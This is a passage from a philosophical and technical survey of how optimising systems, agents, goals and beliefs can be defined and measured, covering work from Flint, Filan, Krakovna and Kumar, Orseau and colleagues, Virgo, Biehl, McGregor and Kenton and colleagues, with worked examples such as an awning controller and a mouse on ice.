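Flint proposed three ways to compare optimising systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly we can divide the system into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimising system.

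| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Recovers from changes in position or speed | Low | Low |
| Ball in a valley with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Also overcomes barriers, but small faults can disable the robot | High | High: change a few memory cells |
| Tree | Regrows after losing leaves, branches or even its trunk | None | Intermediate: change the genes in every cell |
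| Billiard table with moving balls | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The billiard table isn't an optimising system. If someone moves one ball while the others are rolling, the balls will probably all come to rest in different places, and nothing draws them back to the original arrangement.

Adding a robot to the valley makes the system more robust in some ways and less in others. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, but a single wrong bit in the robot's memory might make the robot useless. Another small change might reverse a sign in its calculations and make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

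Flint asked which part of a tree does the optimising and found no good candidate. Natural selection explains why trees exist, but it isn't part of the tree and doesn't drive its growth from a seed. The tree's DNA seems a better candidate because it stays the same while the tree grows, but each cell has its own copy, damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the roots and leaves that supply it. Flint suspected that we look for a central mind in such systems because we imagine that we have one.

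He held that goal-directed agents are a smaller class than optimising systems. The robot belongs to both classes and the tree is only an optimising system, but he didn't explain exactly what makes the difference. If it is duality, the test seems wrong, since an agent whose parts were thoroughly mixed with its surroundings might still have goals. Trees also respond to their circumstances, for example by dropping their leaves as winter approaches.

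The reviewer proposed that agency is optimisation plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. The proposal is more plausible as a description of an ability than as a requirement that an agent start out ignorant, because a being that already knew which world it was in would steer at least as well and would just have nothing to learn. Read strictly, the proposal does require initial ignorance, so an all-knowing being could not be an agent.

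### Bottle caps and livers

Flint also wanted to deal with two counterexamples from Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher. Filan was criticising the idea that a thing optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing did not exist or its parts were scrambled. By this test, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, and a liver optimises its owner's income, because a person without a liver would soon earn nothing. One could exclude the bottle cap by requiring, as Yudkowsky did, that the simplest description of the thing be in terms of goals, but this reply is less convincing for the liver because livers are complicated.

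Flint argues that a capped bottle of water does not meet his definition because the cap only keeps in water that is already there. The target set is therefore no smaller than the basin, and a drop placed outside will not return. Suppose instead that the cap let water in but not out, and the bottle sat in a sealed room full of vapour. The water would collect in the bottle over time, so the system would meet Flint's definition, even though this cap has no more of a mind than an ordinary one.

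Flint's answer to the liver example is that the optimising system is the whole person together with the economy. He compared asking whether the liver is the optimiser to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver does optimise some things, such as the body's chemical balance, and that he had denied only that it optimises income. Flint's approach can accommodate this. If the system is the liver and the blood, the amount of alcohol in the blood falls to almost nothing from many starting levels, while the bank balance isn't part of the system.

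In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), Filan described a case where the error is in the opposite direction. He imagines that he is playing Go well and trying to win. Unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so a test that compares the result with what would happen in his absence implies that he isn't optimising for a win.

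Filan thought that Flint's definition gives the right answer here, perhaps only if the opponent is weak. It correctly counts the game as a system that tends towards a win for Filan's side. But it would give the same answer if Filan had fallen asleep and Shin were making the moves, so it doesn't identify whose goal the win is.

### How small a target has to be

The definition requires a small target set, and the universe as a whole shows that whether a set counts as small can depend on how we measure its size. According to the second law of thermodynamics, a closed system tends towards maximum disorder. For example, 10,000 gas particles in a sealed box will soon spread out fairly evenly between the left and right halves, wherever they start. But if we count the possible arrangements by which half each particle is in, more than 95 per cent of them have between 4,900 and 5,100 particles on the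 left, so the target set contains nearly the whole basin. For the universe, the proportion is much closer to 100 per cent. Flint concluded that the universe is not an optimising system, or at best an extremely weak one.

If we describe the box only by the number of particles on the left, there are 10,001 possible values, and the target contains 201 of them, or about 2 per cent. By this measure, the gas ends up in a fairly small target.

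Counting individual arrangements also causes trouble for the cases Flint wanted to include. By the time the ball comes to rest, friction has turned its motion into heat, which can be distributed among the valley's atoms in an enormous number of ways. If the valley is sealed off, its entropy can't fall, so the set of final states is no smaller than the set of starting states when counted atom by atom. The target is small only if we ignore the heat and consider just the ball's position. Flint suggested assuming an outside source of power or limiting the time we consider. This addresses the problem of systems that eventually run down, but it doesn't settle which details to ignore.

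The size of the basin can be just as arbitrary. A program that sets a ten-bit number to zero has a basin of 1,024 starting values. If the number has 64 bits, the basin has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, but the program is hardly a better optimiser.

An observer also has to choose the target. Flint denied that a satellite is an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. However, traces of air gradually slow a satellite in a low orbit, so if the target is wreckage on the ground, the satellite is much like the ball in the valley. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, Flint's definition does not need an agent's preferences or a baseline probability, but an observer still has to decide which features of a system matter.

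### Solving in one step, and attractors

A program could also find √2 by working out algebraically where the slope is zero. Most people would call this optimisation, but there is no running estimate to overwrite, and a mistake halfway through would produce the wrong answer. Flint's definition therefore covers processes that recover from disturbances, but leaves out some other ways of finding the best option. It would also leave out Leibniz's God, if God created the best universe directly without passing through worse ones. Such a God could still prefer that universe.

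In other respects the definition is very broad. It includes a metal bar whose temperature evens out and a group of small planets that fall into a larger one. In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system tends towards, and Flint accepted that his optimising systems are very close to systems with attractors.

Dovetail, a research group that studies optimisation and agents, accepts this result. Its page *Defining optimization* treats attractors as optimisers but reserves the name "agents" for a more interesting class. *Draft introduction to optimization* takes a similar view, but notes that someone could afterwards declare whatever path a system took to be the ordering it was climbing. Ann's row of coins raised the same problem for optimisation power. A broad definition of optimisation does no harm as long as we don't treat meeting it as evidence of having goals.

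### Eaters and glider guns

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, made Flint's ideas more precise by applying them to the grid of cells that Dennett had used to discuss patterns. They worked through examples on paper instead of running experiments. A pattern is any arrangement of live cells, and its context is the rest of the grid. They gave the following definitions:

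- A pattern is robust for a target within a set of contexts if, whichever of those contexts someone places it in, the game eventually reaches the target.
- The pattern's basin of attraction for that target is the largest set of contexts in which this is true.
- A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each of them, a small change would produce a pattern that is robust for that goal within a shared set of contexts.

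Their counterpart to the ball in the valley is an "eater", which destroys small moving patterns called gliders. If the board otherwise contains only gliders heading for the eater, the eater will eventually be alone. A glider resembles the satellite because, if a collision deflects it, it will not return to its old path. A stationary block of cells resembles the bottle cap.

A "glider gun", which repeatedly produces gliders, is retargetable because rotating it can make it fire into any quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a computer is also retargetable, because changing its input changes what it calculates. But a stray glider could also change the input, so being easy to retarget may make a pattern less robust. Krakovna and Kumar left open how general this conflict is.

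They also left the meaning of "small" open, after considering the number of cells changed, the area those cells cover and the length of the shortest description of the change. They had originally counted the empty board as an optimising system because small groups of cells die out on it. For example, a single live cell dies at the next step. They then realised that by the same reasoning every finite pattern would qualify, since a single live cell also dies in the empty space around the pattern.

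Their definitions partly bring back the division between agent and environment that Flint had tried to avoid. The Game of Life has no built-in boundary between the two, so the observer must choose which cells count as the pattern to be moved from one context to another. This choice lets us ask what the pattern would do elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the pattern has a point of view.

### What a measure of optimisation can be

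Other researchers kept Yudkowsky's idea of measuring optimisation against a default but wanted the measure to reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of 1/3. One action guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Another gives an equal chance of the worst and the best, so its expected utility is 2. Yudkowsky's formula gives the first action −log₂(2/3), or about 0.58 bits, and the second an average of about 0.79 bits, even though the second has lower expected utility.

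*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried setting the worst outcome's utility to zero, then measuring how much of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding a bad enough outcome that has no chance of happening can make the measured optimisation arbitrarily small.

A sequel published later in 2023 set out six formal conditions for a better measure:

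- It changes smoothly as the probabilities and utilities change.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same amount to every utility makes no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- The score for a random choice between two actions is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

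The sequel proved that the only measures meeting these conditions are versions of expected utility rescaled so that the default scores zero. In the umbrella example, suppose the walker leaves the umbrella at home by default, with an expected utility of 4. Taking it has an expected utility of 5, and the best and worst outcomes are worth 10 and 0. One permitted measure gives taking the umbrella a score of (5 − 4) / (10 − 0) = 0.1. This score is sensible but adds little information beyond expected utility.

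A seventh, informal condition was that the measure be "interesting and not weird". The theorem doesn't prove that all seven conditions conflict, because nobody defined "interesting" mathematically. But the result makes it unlikely that a measure of this kind will do for optimisation what Shannon's did for information.

Garrabrant suggested giving up the condition about averages. His proposal measures how far one would have to shift the default probabilities, at a minimum, to get a result at least as good in expectation. If p is the default probability of an outcome and q is its new probability, the size of the shift is:

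Σ p × log₂(p/q)

Suppose success and failure are equally likely by default. Raising the chance of success to 0.9 scores 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. Raising it to 0.99 scores about 2.33 bits, and guaranteeing success scores infinity. Changes that do nothing to improve the result earn no credit. (When an action makes things worse, a separate term measures the shift needed to get back to the default level.)

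Garrabrant's measure satisfies the other five formal conditions. As with Yudkowsky's formula, an observer must supply the utilities and the default, and a being without limits could get the highest possible score.

### Whether retargetability supplies a preference

*Order-theoretic optimization* warns that an optimising system may contain no optimiser, and therefore "no one" to say what is better or worse. A system can therefore meet Flint's definition without having a preference. Ranking a tree's states by size, or the ball's positions by height, doesn't show that the tree or the ball prefers some of them to others.

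A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that uncertainty distinguishes agency from optimisation. On this view, optimisation requires only an ordering of states, but an agent also needs a utility function to choose between actions whose results are uncertain, as the walker with the umbrella did. This explains why agents with limited information need more than an ordering. It doesn't show that preference requires uncertainty, because an agent who knew the result of every action could choose by the ordering alone.

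Retargetability is a more promising addition. Flint suggested that small changes which redirect a system without making it less robust may point to something like an agent. If changing a few memory cells makes the robot seek the top of the valley instead of the bottom, those cells are a good candidate for where its goal is stored. The robot can use the same abilities to pursue either goal, whereas redirecting the ball would require reshaping the valley.

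But retargetability isn't sufficient for having a preference. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains, but that won't persuade people who doubt that thermostats have preferences. Moving a small gate at a fork in a marble run can send every marble to a different tray, yet hardly anyone would say that the marble run has preferences.

Being easy to retarget doesn't seem necessary for having preferences or goals either. A woman's love for her children may depend on so much of her brain that no microscopic change could redirect it, but it would still be her preference. Engineers could also store a robot's goal in a thousand places and have the robot repair any copy that differed from the rest. This would make the robot much harder to retarget, but it would still pursue the same goal in the same way.

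If preferences had to be retargetable, a being that could prevent every change to itself would have no preferences, so the constitutive claim would be true for limits on power. The examples of the woman and the robot are good reasons to reject that requirement. Retargetability can help an investigator find where a system stores its target, but whether the target is the system's own goal depends on what else the system does with it.

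## Testing whether a system can be read as having beliefs and goals, 2018 to 2025

To find out whether a target is the system's own, an investigator can observe the system's behaviour or examine its internal workings. Between 2018 and 2025, several researchers used one of these methods to express Dennett's intentional stance mathematically. One group compared how well goals and mechanical rules predict behaviour. Others worked out the conditions under which an observer can consistently attribute beliefs and goals to a system. Even a doorstop meets some of these conditions, so the harder problem is to tell which attributions are useful.

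### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing a thing that receives inputs and produces outputs. A "device" description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An "agent" description names a goal and predicts that the thing will usually do whatever best achieves it. The observer starts by treating the two as equally likely, works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

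P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) / [P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their agent descriptions, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons and made mistakes at an unknown rate. In their device descriptions, its next move depended only on its last move and what was directly in front of it. The device descriptions therefore covered 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ different rules.

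When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions gave its path a probability of about 1 in 82,000 and the device descriptions about 1 in 77 million. The first is over 900 times larger, so the formula gives a probability of 0.999 that the triangle was an agent. The table shows minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so lower scores mean better predictions:

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
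|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

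The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because the observer allowed agents to change goals. If each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the agent score would be 92.14 and the triangle would count as a device. The formula has no option for "neither", so it gave the random triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device, even though neither description predicted it well.

Orseau and colleagues thought a thermostat would be a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They contrasted it with a neural network trained to play the board game Go. Even if the network only reacts to each position without searching ahead, its mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

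The result also depends on how much the observer can calculate. An observer with unlimited computing power could consider every rule a program can follow, halving a rule's starting probability for each extra bit in its program. Some of these programs work out what a goal-seeking agent would do and then do it. Adding a program of fixed length therefore turns any agent description into a device description, so even a very long record of behaviour could favour the agent description only by a limited amount.

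Orseau and colleagues suggested also penalising slow programs, which greatly increases the penalty on this translation. But their agent descriptions aren't penalised for the calculations involved in planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent. They proposed an extra penalty on goals to compensate. An observer who, like Nozick's Martians, can ignore how much calculation a description requires has much less reason to call anything an agent.

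### Beliefs that update correctly

A different approach starts from the system's internal states. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, asked when an observer can treat those states as beliefs about something hidden from the system. The observer has to supply two things:

- a model of how the hidden thing changes and what inputs it causes;
- a map that gives each internal state a set of probabilities about the hidden thing.

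The interpretation is consistent if the probabilities always change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose an input s can move the system from state y to state y′. For every hidden state h, the probabilities must satisfy:

P(h comes next and the input is s, according to y) = P(the input is s, according to y) × P(h, according to y′)

Consider a machine with two states, Out and In, that controls the awning over a café terrace. At the end of each hour, a sensor reports whether it rained. The machine puts the awning out for the next hour if it did and pulls it in if it didn't. An observer might model the weather by assuming that the sensor is always right and that each hour's weather matches the last hour's with probability 0.8. The observer then reads Out as "the chance of rain this hour is 0.8" and In as "the chance of rain this hour is 0.2". We can check this reading by hand:

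1. In state Out, the chance of rain both this hour and next is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance of rain this hour but not next is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
2. If the sensor reports rain, the chance of rain next hour is therefore 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8. The machine stays in Out, which stands for 0.8, so the reading passes.
3. The chance of a dry hour followed by rain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance of two dry hours is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
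4. If the sensor reports no rain, the chance of rain next hour is therefore 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2. The machine moves to In, which stands for 0.2.
5. Starting from In gives the same answers, 0.8 after rain and 0.2 after a dry hour.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added goals and actions to the earlier account, which gave the machine only beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. An observer can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if the beliefs attributed to it update correctly and its output in each of its own states is the best action given those beliefs.

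Suppose the observer gives the awning a reward of 1 for each hour when it is out and it's raining, or in and it's dry, and 0 otherwise. The awning doesn't affect the weather, so the best action is the one with the higher expected reward this hour. In state Out, having the awning out has an expected reward of 0.8, and having it in has 0.2. When the state is In, having it out has 0.2 and having it in has 0.8. The machine takes the best action in both states, so it counts as solving the problem of keeping customers dry.

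A very different reading works equally well. Suppose the observer assumes that the weather changes each hour with probability 0.8. After an hour of rain, the chance of more rain is 0.2, so Out now stands for a 0.2 chance of rain and In for 0.8. If the reward is for shading customers when it is dry and leaving the terrace open when it rains, the machine again makes the best choice every time. We can say that it wants to keep off the rain and expects the weather to last, or that it wants to keep off the sun and expects the weather to change. Nothing in the machine favours either reading, though the designer's intentions might. The machine never receives the reward under either reading. The test doesn't depend on the actual weather either, so if someone moved the machine to a desert, its attributed beliefs would be wrong but still consistent.

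This is a precise version of Dennett's point that the beliefs we attribute depend on the desires we attribute. Biehl and Virgo said their test differs from his because he asked whether describing a system as having beliefs and desires improves our predictions, while they asked only whether the description fits the system.

The test is also too strict for most real machines. Virgo and colleagues proved that if every input has some chance of moving a machine from any state to any other, the beliefs attributed to it must be the same in every state. Suppose the awning's motor can stick or run by mistake, so that after either report the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in the wrong state. Both states can then follow a report of rain, so both must stand for the same probability, and the machine's only consistent beliefs are ones that never change. It would be odd if such a rare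 fault could deprive a machine of its beliefs. The condition covers only exact reasoning, but they expected that similar conditions could describe approximate reasoning, which would presumably tolerate small faults.

Neither definition requires the system to be ignorant, because a POMDP can include hidden facts but does not have to. If the observer's model has the sensor report the coming hour's weather perfectly, Out means that rain is certain and In means that dry weather is certain. The awning still counts as solving its problem.

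### Good regulators and their models

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They used "model" to mean something that behaves like a simplified version of the thing it controls. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the 1970 theorem shows only that regulators without unnecessary complexity are models, which is a weaker claim than the title makes. Researchers in artificial life have also built many machines that perform their tasks without any apparent model.

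Virgo and colleagues proved a more general result by changing what "model" means. On their account, a regulator has a model if an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its surroundings that update consistently. These beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) had already connected the old and new meanings of "model", but only for controllers that can observe everything about what they control.

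For example, suppose a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and its sensor can detect only those two temperatures. The temperature rises by one degree per step while the heating is on and falls by one degree per step while it is off. If the heating starts on at 19 degrees, it will always be either on at 19 or 20 degrees or off at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore attribute to the thermostat the belief "it is 19 or 20 degrees" when the heating is on, and "it is 20 or 21 degrees" when it is off.

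These beliefs update correctly. If the heating is on and the room was at 19 or 20, the room will next be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then detects 21, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief includes 21 as a possibility. If the sensor detects neither limit, the room must be at exactly 20. The belief attributed to the thermostat is only "19 or 20", but Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to become less specific than the evidence, as when a person forgets details.

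Virgo and colleagues generalised the example. The observer chooses a set of acceptable conditions, which in the example is any temperature from 19 to 21. Something is a good regulator if it and its surroundings can start in acceptable conditions and stay there indefinitely. They proved that something is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that conditions are acceptable.

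The acceptable conditions can also include the regulator's own state, so an animal that keeps its body temperature steady has a model of its surroundings in this sense. So does the heating controller that keeps a room at 20 degrees by following a perfect schedule, although it didn't count as purposeful under the 1943 definition because it used no feedback. The new theorem applies whether or not the regulator receives useful information.

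The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state and so always "believes" that the door is in one of the positions that will keep it open. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the model trivial. At the other extreme, they describe a detective who rules out suspects as evidence comes in, and whose attributed beliefs follow what the detective has learned. They think many systems fall between these extremes but don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is.

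An observer has to choose where the regulator ends, which conditions are acceptable, and how the regulator should maintain them. Virgo and colleagues suggest that there might be biological reasons to prefer some choices, such as counting only conditions in which an organism still exists as acceptable. Using Jonas's idea to choose the goal in this way would not stop the theorem from applying to doorstops.

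### Goals with a hidden success signal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo considered only a system's policy, not its internal states. They assumed that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching it once.

To attribute beliefs and a goal to the system, the observer describes an environment that it might be acting in. This "teleo-environment" receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system doesn't receive. The goal is to make "success" happen at least once. McGregor and colleagues say that the observer may attribute this goal to the system, together with the belief that it is in that environment, if no other policy would have a better chance of achieving the goal than the system's own. The system's real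 surroundings can be completely different.

They then proved that for every deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, there is an environment in which that policy is better than all others. The proof, in McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, uses an environment designed to reward whatever the system would do anyway:

1. At each step the environment sends a random sensor reading and gives the success signal with probability 3/4.
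2. It also checks whether the system has done exactly what the chosen policy prescribes. After the first departure from the policy, success becomes impossible forever.
3. A system that follows the policy has a chance of only (1/4)ⁿ of still being without a success after n steps. This shrinks towards zero, so the system is certain to succeed eventually.
4. A system with any other policy has some chance of departing from the chosen one before it has succeeded, and so has some chance of never succeeding.

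The signal comes at the same time as the action, so a system that first departs from the policy on its third action, for example, has had three chances. It fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.

Any probability between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4, because the system must always have something left to lose.

A stone that never does anything follows a deterministic policy. That policy is therefore ideal for a being that believes it will lose all hope of success if it ever moves. Dennett's lectern can be read as having much the same beliefs. Likewise, a chess program's moves, including its blunders, are ideal for the goal of making exactly those moves.

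A policy that involves chance can't be the only best policy for any goal. Tossing a coin to choose between two actions, for example, is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do as well or better. The coin-tossing policy may still tie for best, and every policy ties in an environment where success is impossible. An observer can therefore attribute some goal to any system, but can find a goal for which the system's behaviour is the only best policy if and only if that behaviour is deterministic.

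McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for identifying agents by their behaviour. Someone might hope that systems with goals behave in some special way, so that enough observation would reveal which ones they are. But if any goal and any environment are allowed, there is no such special way of behaving. (Causal tests of agency also use information about how a system came to have its policy.)

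The theorem doesn't refute Orseau and colleagues' test, but it shows that the test relies on restrictions that can't be derived from the behaviour. They allowed only four goals and fixed the map in advance. If they had also allowed the goal of making the exact 100 moves that the random triangle made, they could have described the triangle as a perfect agent. Specifying that goal would have taken 200 bits, no fewer than listing the moves. The test works if the observer penalises long descriptions or excludes strange goals.

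### Acting as if one has not yet succeeded

Since the system never receives the success signal, it can't always tell whether it has already achieved its goal. This affects how its attributed beliefs should change over time. McGregor and colleagues give an example with two environments that the system can't tell apart:

- With probability 0.9, the system succeeds on the first step and enters environment X, where action A would bring another success.
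- With probability 0.1, it doesn't succeed and enters environment Y, where action B would bring its first success.

A system that updated its beliefs in the usual way would think it was probably in X and choose A, which would give it a 0.9 chance of succeeding at least once. Choosing B would guarantee at least one success, because either it had already succeeded or B would work. The best policy is therefore to act as if it were in Y, even though that is probably false. People reason like this when they are fairly sure they locked the front door but go back anyway, because turning the key only matters if the door is unlocked.

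McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding way of updating "value-laden filtering". At each step, it updates the attributed beliefs on what the system did and sensed, and on the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues proved that if a policy is optimal for some environment, the rest of the policy after any series of events is optimal for the environment updated in this way.

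Ordinary updating also works if the observer attributes a slightly different environment to the system, one in which success can happen only once. The system then believes, correctly, that it is probably in X. But nothing it does in X can bring success any more, so it chooses B in case it is in Y. Its behaviour therefore fits two descriptions: the system is sure it is in Y, or it thinks it is probably in X but has nothing to gain there. So behaviour doesn't determine even how likely the system thinks it is to be in X.

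McGregor and colleagues also show that if only one policy is optimal in an environment, the system following it can never be certain that it has already succeeded. If it were certain, it could do anything from then on and be no worse off, so several policies would be equally good. This resembles Mises's view that a being with everything it wants has no reason to act. But the result depends on the kind of goal McGregor and colleagues chose, which ends once it is achieved. Keeping a room warm is never finished, so a system that knew it had succeeded so far would still have something to do.

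### Limited memory and the absent-minded driver

Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so they can't follow every policy. McGregor and colleagues represent these limits by restricting the set of policies available to a system. A policy is then optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy in that set.

They illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver is on a motorway with endless identical exits and wants to turn off at the second. The driver has no memory and never knows whether they have passed an exit. All they can do is turn off with the same probability p every time. To succeed they must continue once and then turn off, so:

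P(success) = (1 − p) × p

A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off drives on forever, so both always fail. A driver who turns off at each exit with probability 0.25 or 0.75 succeeds with probability 0.1875. The best choice is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds with probability 0.25. A driver who could remember passing the first exit would succeed every time.

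Tossing a coin is the single best policy that a driver without memory could follow, but when all policies are allowed, one that involves chance is never the only best one. An observer who overlooked the driver's poor memory would therefore find no goal for which coin-tossing was the only best policy, while one who knew about it could explain the coin-tossing by the goal of taking the second exit. We may have to know a limited system's limits to infer its goal.

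The driver's beliefs also stop updating correctly. Once the driver has passed the first exit, value-laden filtering would give them the belief that the next exit is the one they want, so they should turn off for certain, but they still toss a coin. McGregor and colleagues proved that filtering works for any set of policies that allows splicing, meaning that if two policies in the set could both have produced some history, the set also contains one that follows the first policy and switches to the second after that history. The policies available to a driver without memory don't allow splicing, because switching from "continue" to "turn off" after one exit requires remembering the exit.

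Lack of memory therefore changes what the driver should do and whether we can credit them with beliefs that track events, but not their goal of taking the second exit. The example supports the explanatory claim because the memory limit explains the coin-tossing. It gives no reason to think that a driver with a perfect memory would want to take that exit any less.

Limits on computation can also affect which beliefs a system has. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, someone believes a jar holds seven biscuits but doesn't believe that the number of biscuits squared is 49. Their framework can't distinguish these beliefs, because they are true in exactly the same situations. A being that saw every consequence of its beliefs would never hold one without the other.

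### Separating useful from empty attributions

McGregor and colleagues' theorems show which beliefs and goals can be attributed to a system, but don't show which attributions are useful. Under their definition, a perfect chess player could be given the goal of winning or the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. They doubt that the second kind of attribution will often be useful, and suspect that the difference between the two has to do with bounded rationality, which they say they have only begun to consider.

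Restricting the system's policies alone will not rule out any empty attributions. The environment in the proof makes the chosen policy better than every other policy, so it is still the best in any smaller set that includes it. The observer would have to restrict the attributed environments as well, perhaps to ones simpler than the system itself. This might exclude the environment in the proof, which has to contain a copy of the policy to check each move against.

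To confirm the suspicion, someone would need to do four things:

1. Define usefulness without mentioning the system's limits. For example, an attribution might be useful if it lets a particular observer predict the system more accurately, or with less calculation, than the best mechanical description.
2. Specify the limits on the system and the range of goals and environments that the observer may attribute, before looking at how the system behaves.
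3. Prove that, given these limits, some policies have a useful attribution and others have none.
4. Prove that this difference disappears if we remove the limits on the system and leave those on the observer unchanged.

The fourth step looks doubtful. Suppose a chess program had unlimited computing power and always played perfectly. As with Deep Blue, a human opponent could predict that it would win but not how. Attributing the goal of winning to this program would be at least as useful for predicting it as it would be for an ordinary program. The attribution is useful in this case because of the opponent's limits, not the program's.

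A chess program's limits could provide evidence about its goal. An ordinary chess program makes more mistakes when it has less time or the position is complicated. This pattern makes sense if the program is trying to win but sometimes can't work out how. The trivial goal of making exactly the moves it made also fits every mistake, but it doesn't explain why mistakes are more common when winning moves are harder to find. A perfect player would make no mistakes for observers to use as evidence, but it could still be trying to win.

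## Measuring goals and world models in artificial agents, 2022 to 2026

A chess program's mistakes are indirect evidence of what it is trying to do. A more direct test is to change what its moves achieve. For example, researchers could change the rules so that giving checkmate loses the game, then see whether the program starts avoiding checkmate. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers turned tests of this kind into definitions and theorems, and tried some of them out on software.

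### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues thought Orseau and colleagues' test could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the test considers only what a system actually does.

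Their main example is a mouse on an icy square, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- if it tries to go right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
- if it tries to go left, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

The mouse should therefore go right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two numbers swap. They also swap if the placement of the cheese doesn't change but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that has had time to learn about either change will go left, and it is an agent because it adapts in this way.

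The same method can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. Suppose the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same on both squares. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will still switch the machine on whenever the room is cold. As Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*, this makes the room colder still. If the designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have wired the switch the other way round, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say much the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, a method that uses rewards to shape behaviour, because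 the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't. Biehl and Virgo instead consider only the machine, however it came to exist.

Including the creation process means that a population of trees, taken together with natural selection, seems to count as an agent, because selection would eventually favour shorter trees if being tall stopped bringing them more light. Yet natural selection has no point of view. This may not matter to someone who wants to find systems that influence the world in a directed way, but it suggests that adapting to consequences is not enough for having preferences.

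The definition doesn't require ignorance either. The mouse must be able to find out that the ice has changed, but a mouse that knew everything would adapt at once. The test is harder to apply to a being whose intentions always come true, because its actions could not have worked differently. This limitation of the test gives no reason to think that such a being has no goals.

### Goal-directedness in bits

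MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, objected that Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on an arbitrary choice about which variables describe how the world works, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and which describe single events, such as one slip. If a model of the same mouse leaves out variables of the first kind, the procedure finds no agent in it. The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no result, whereas MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure degrees of goal-directedness.

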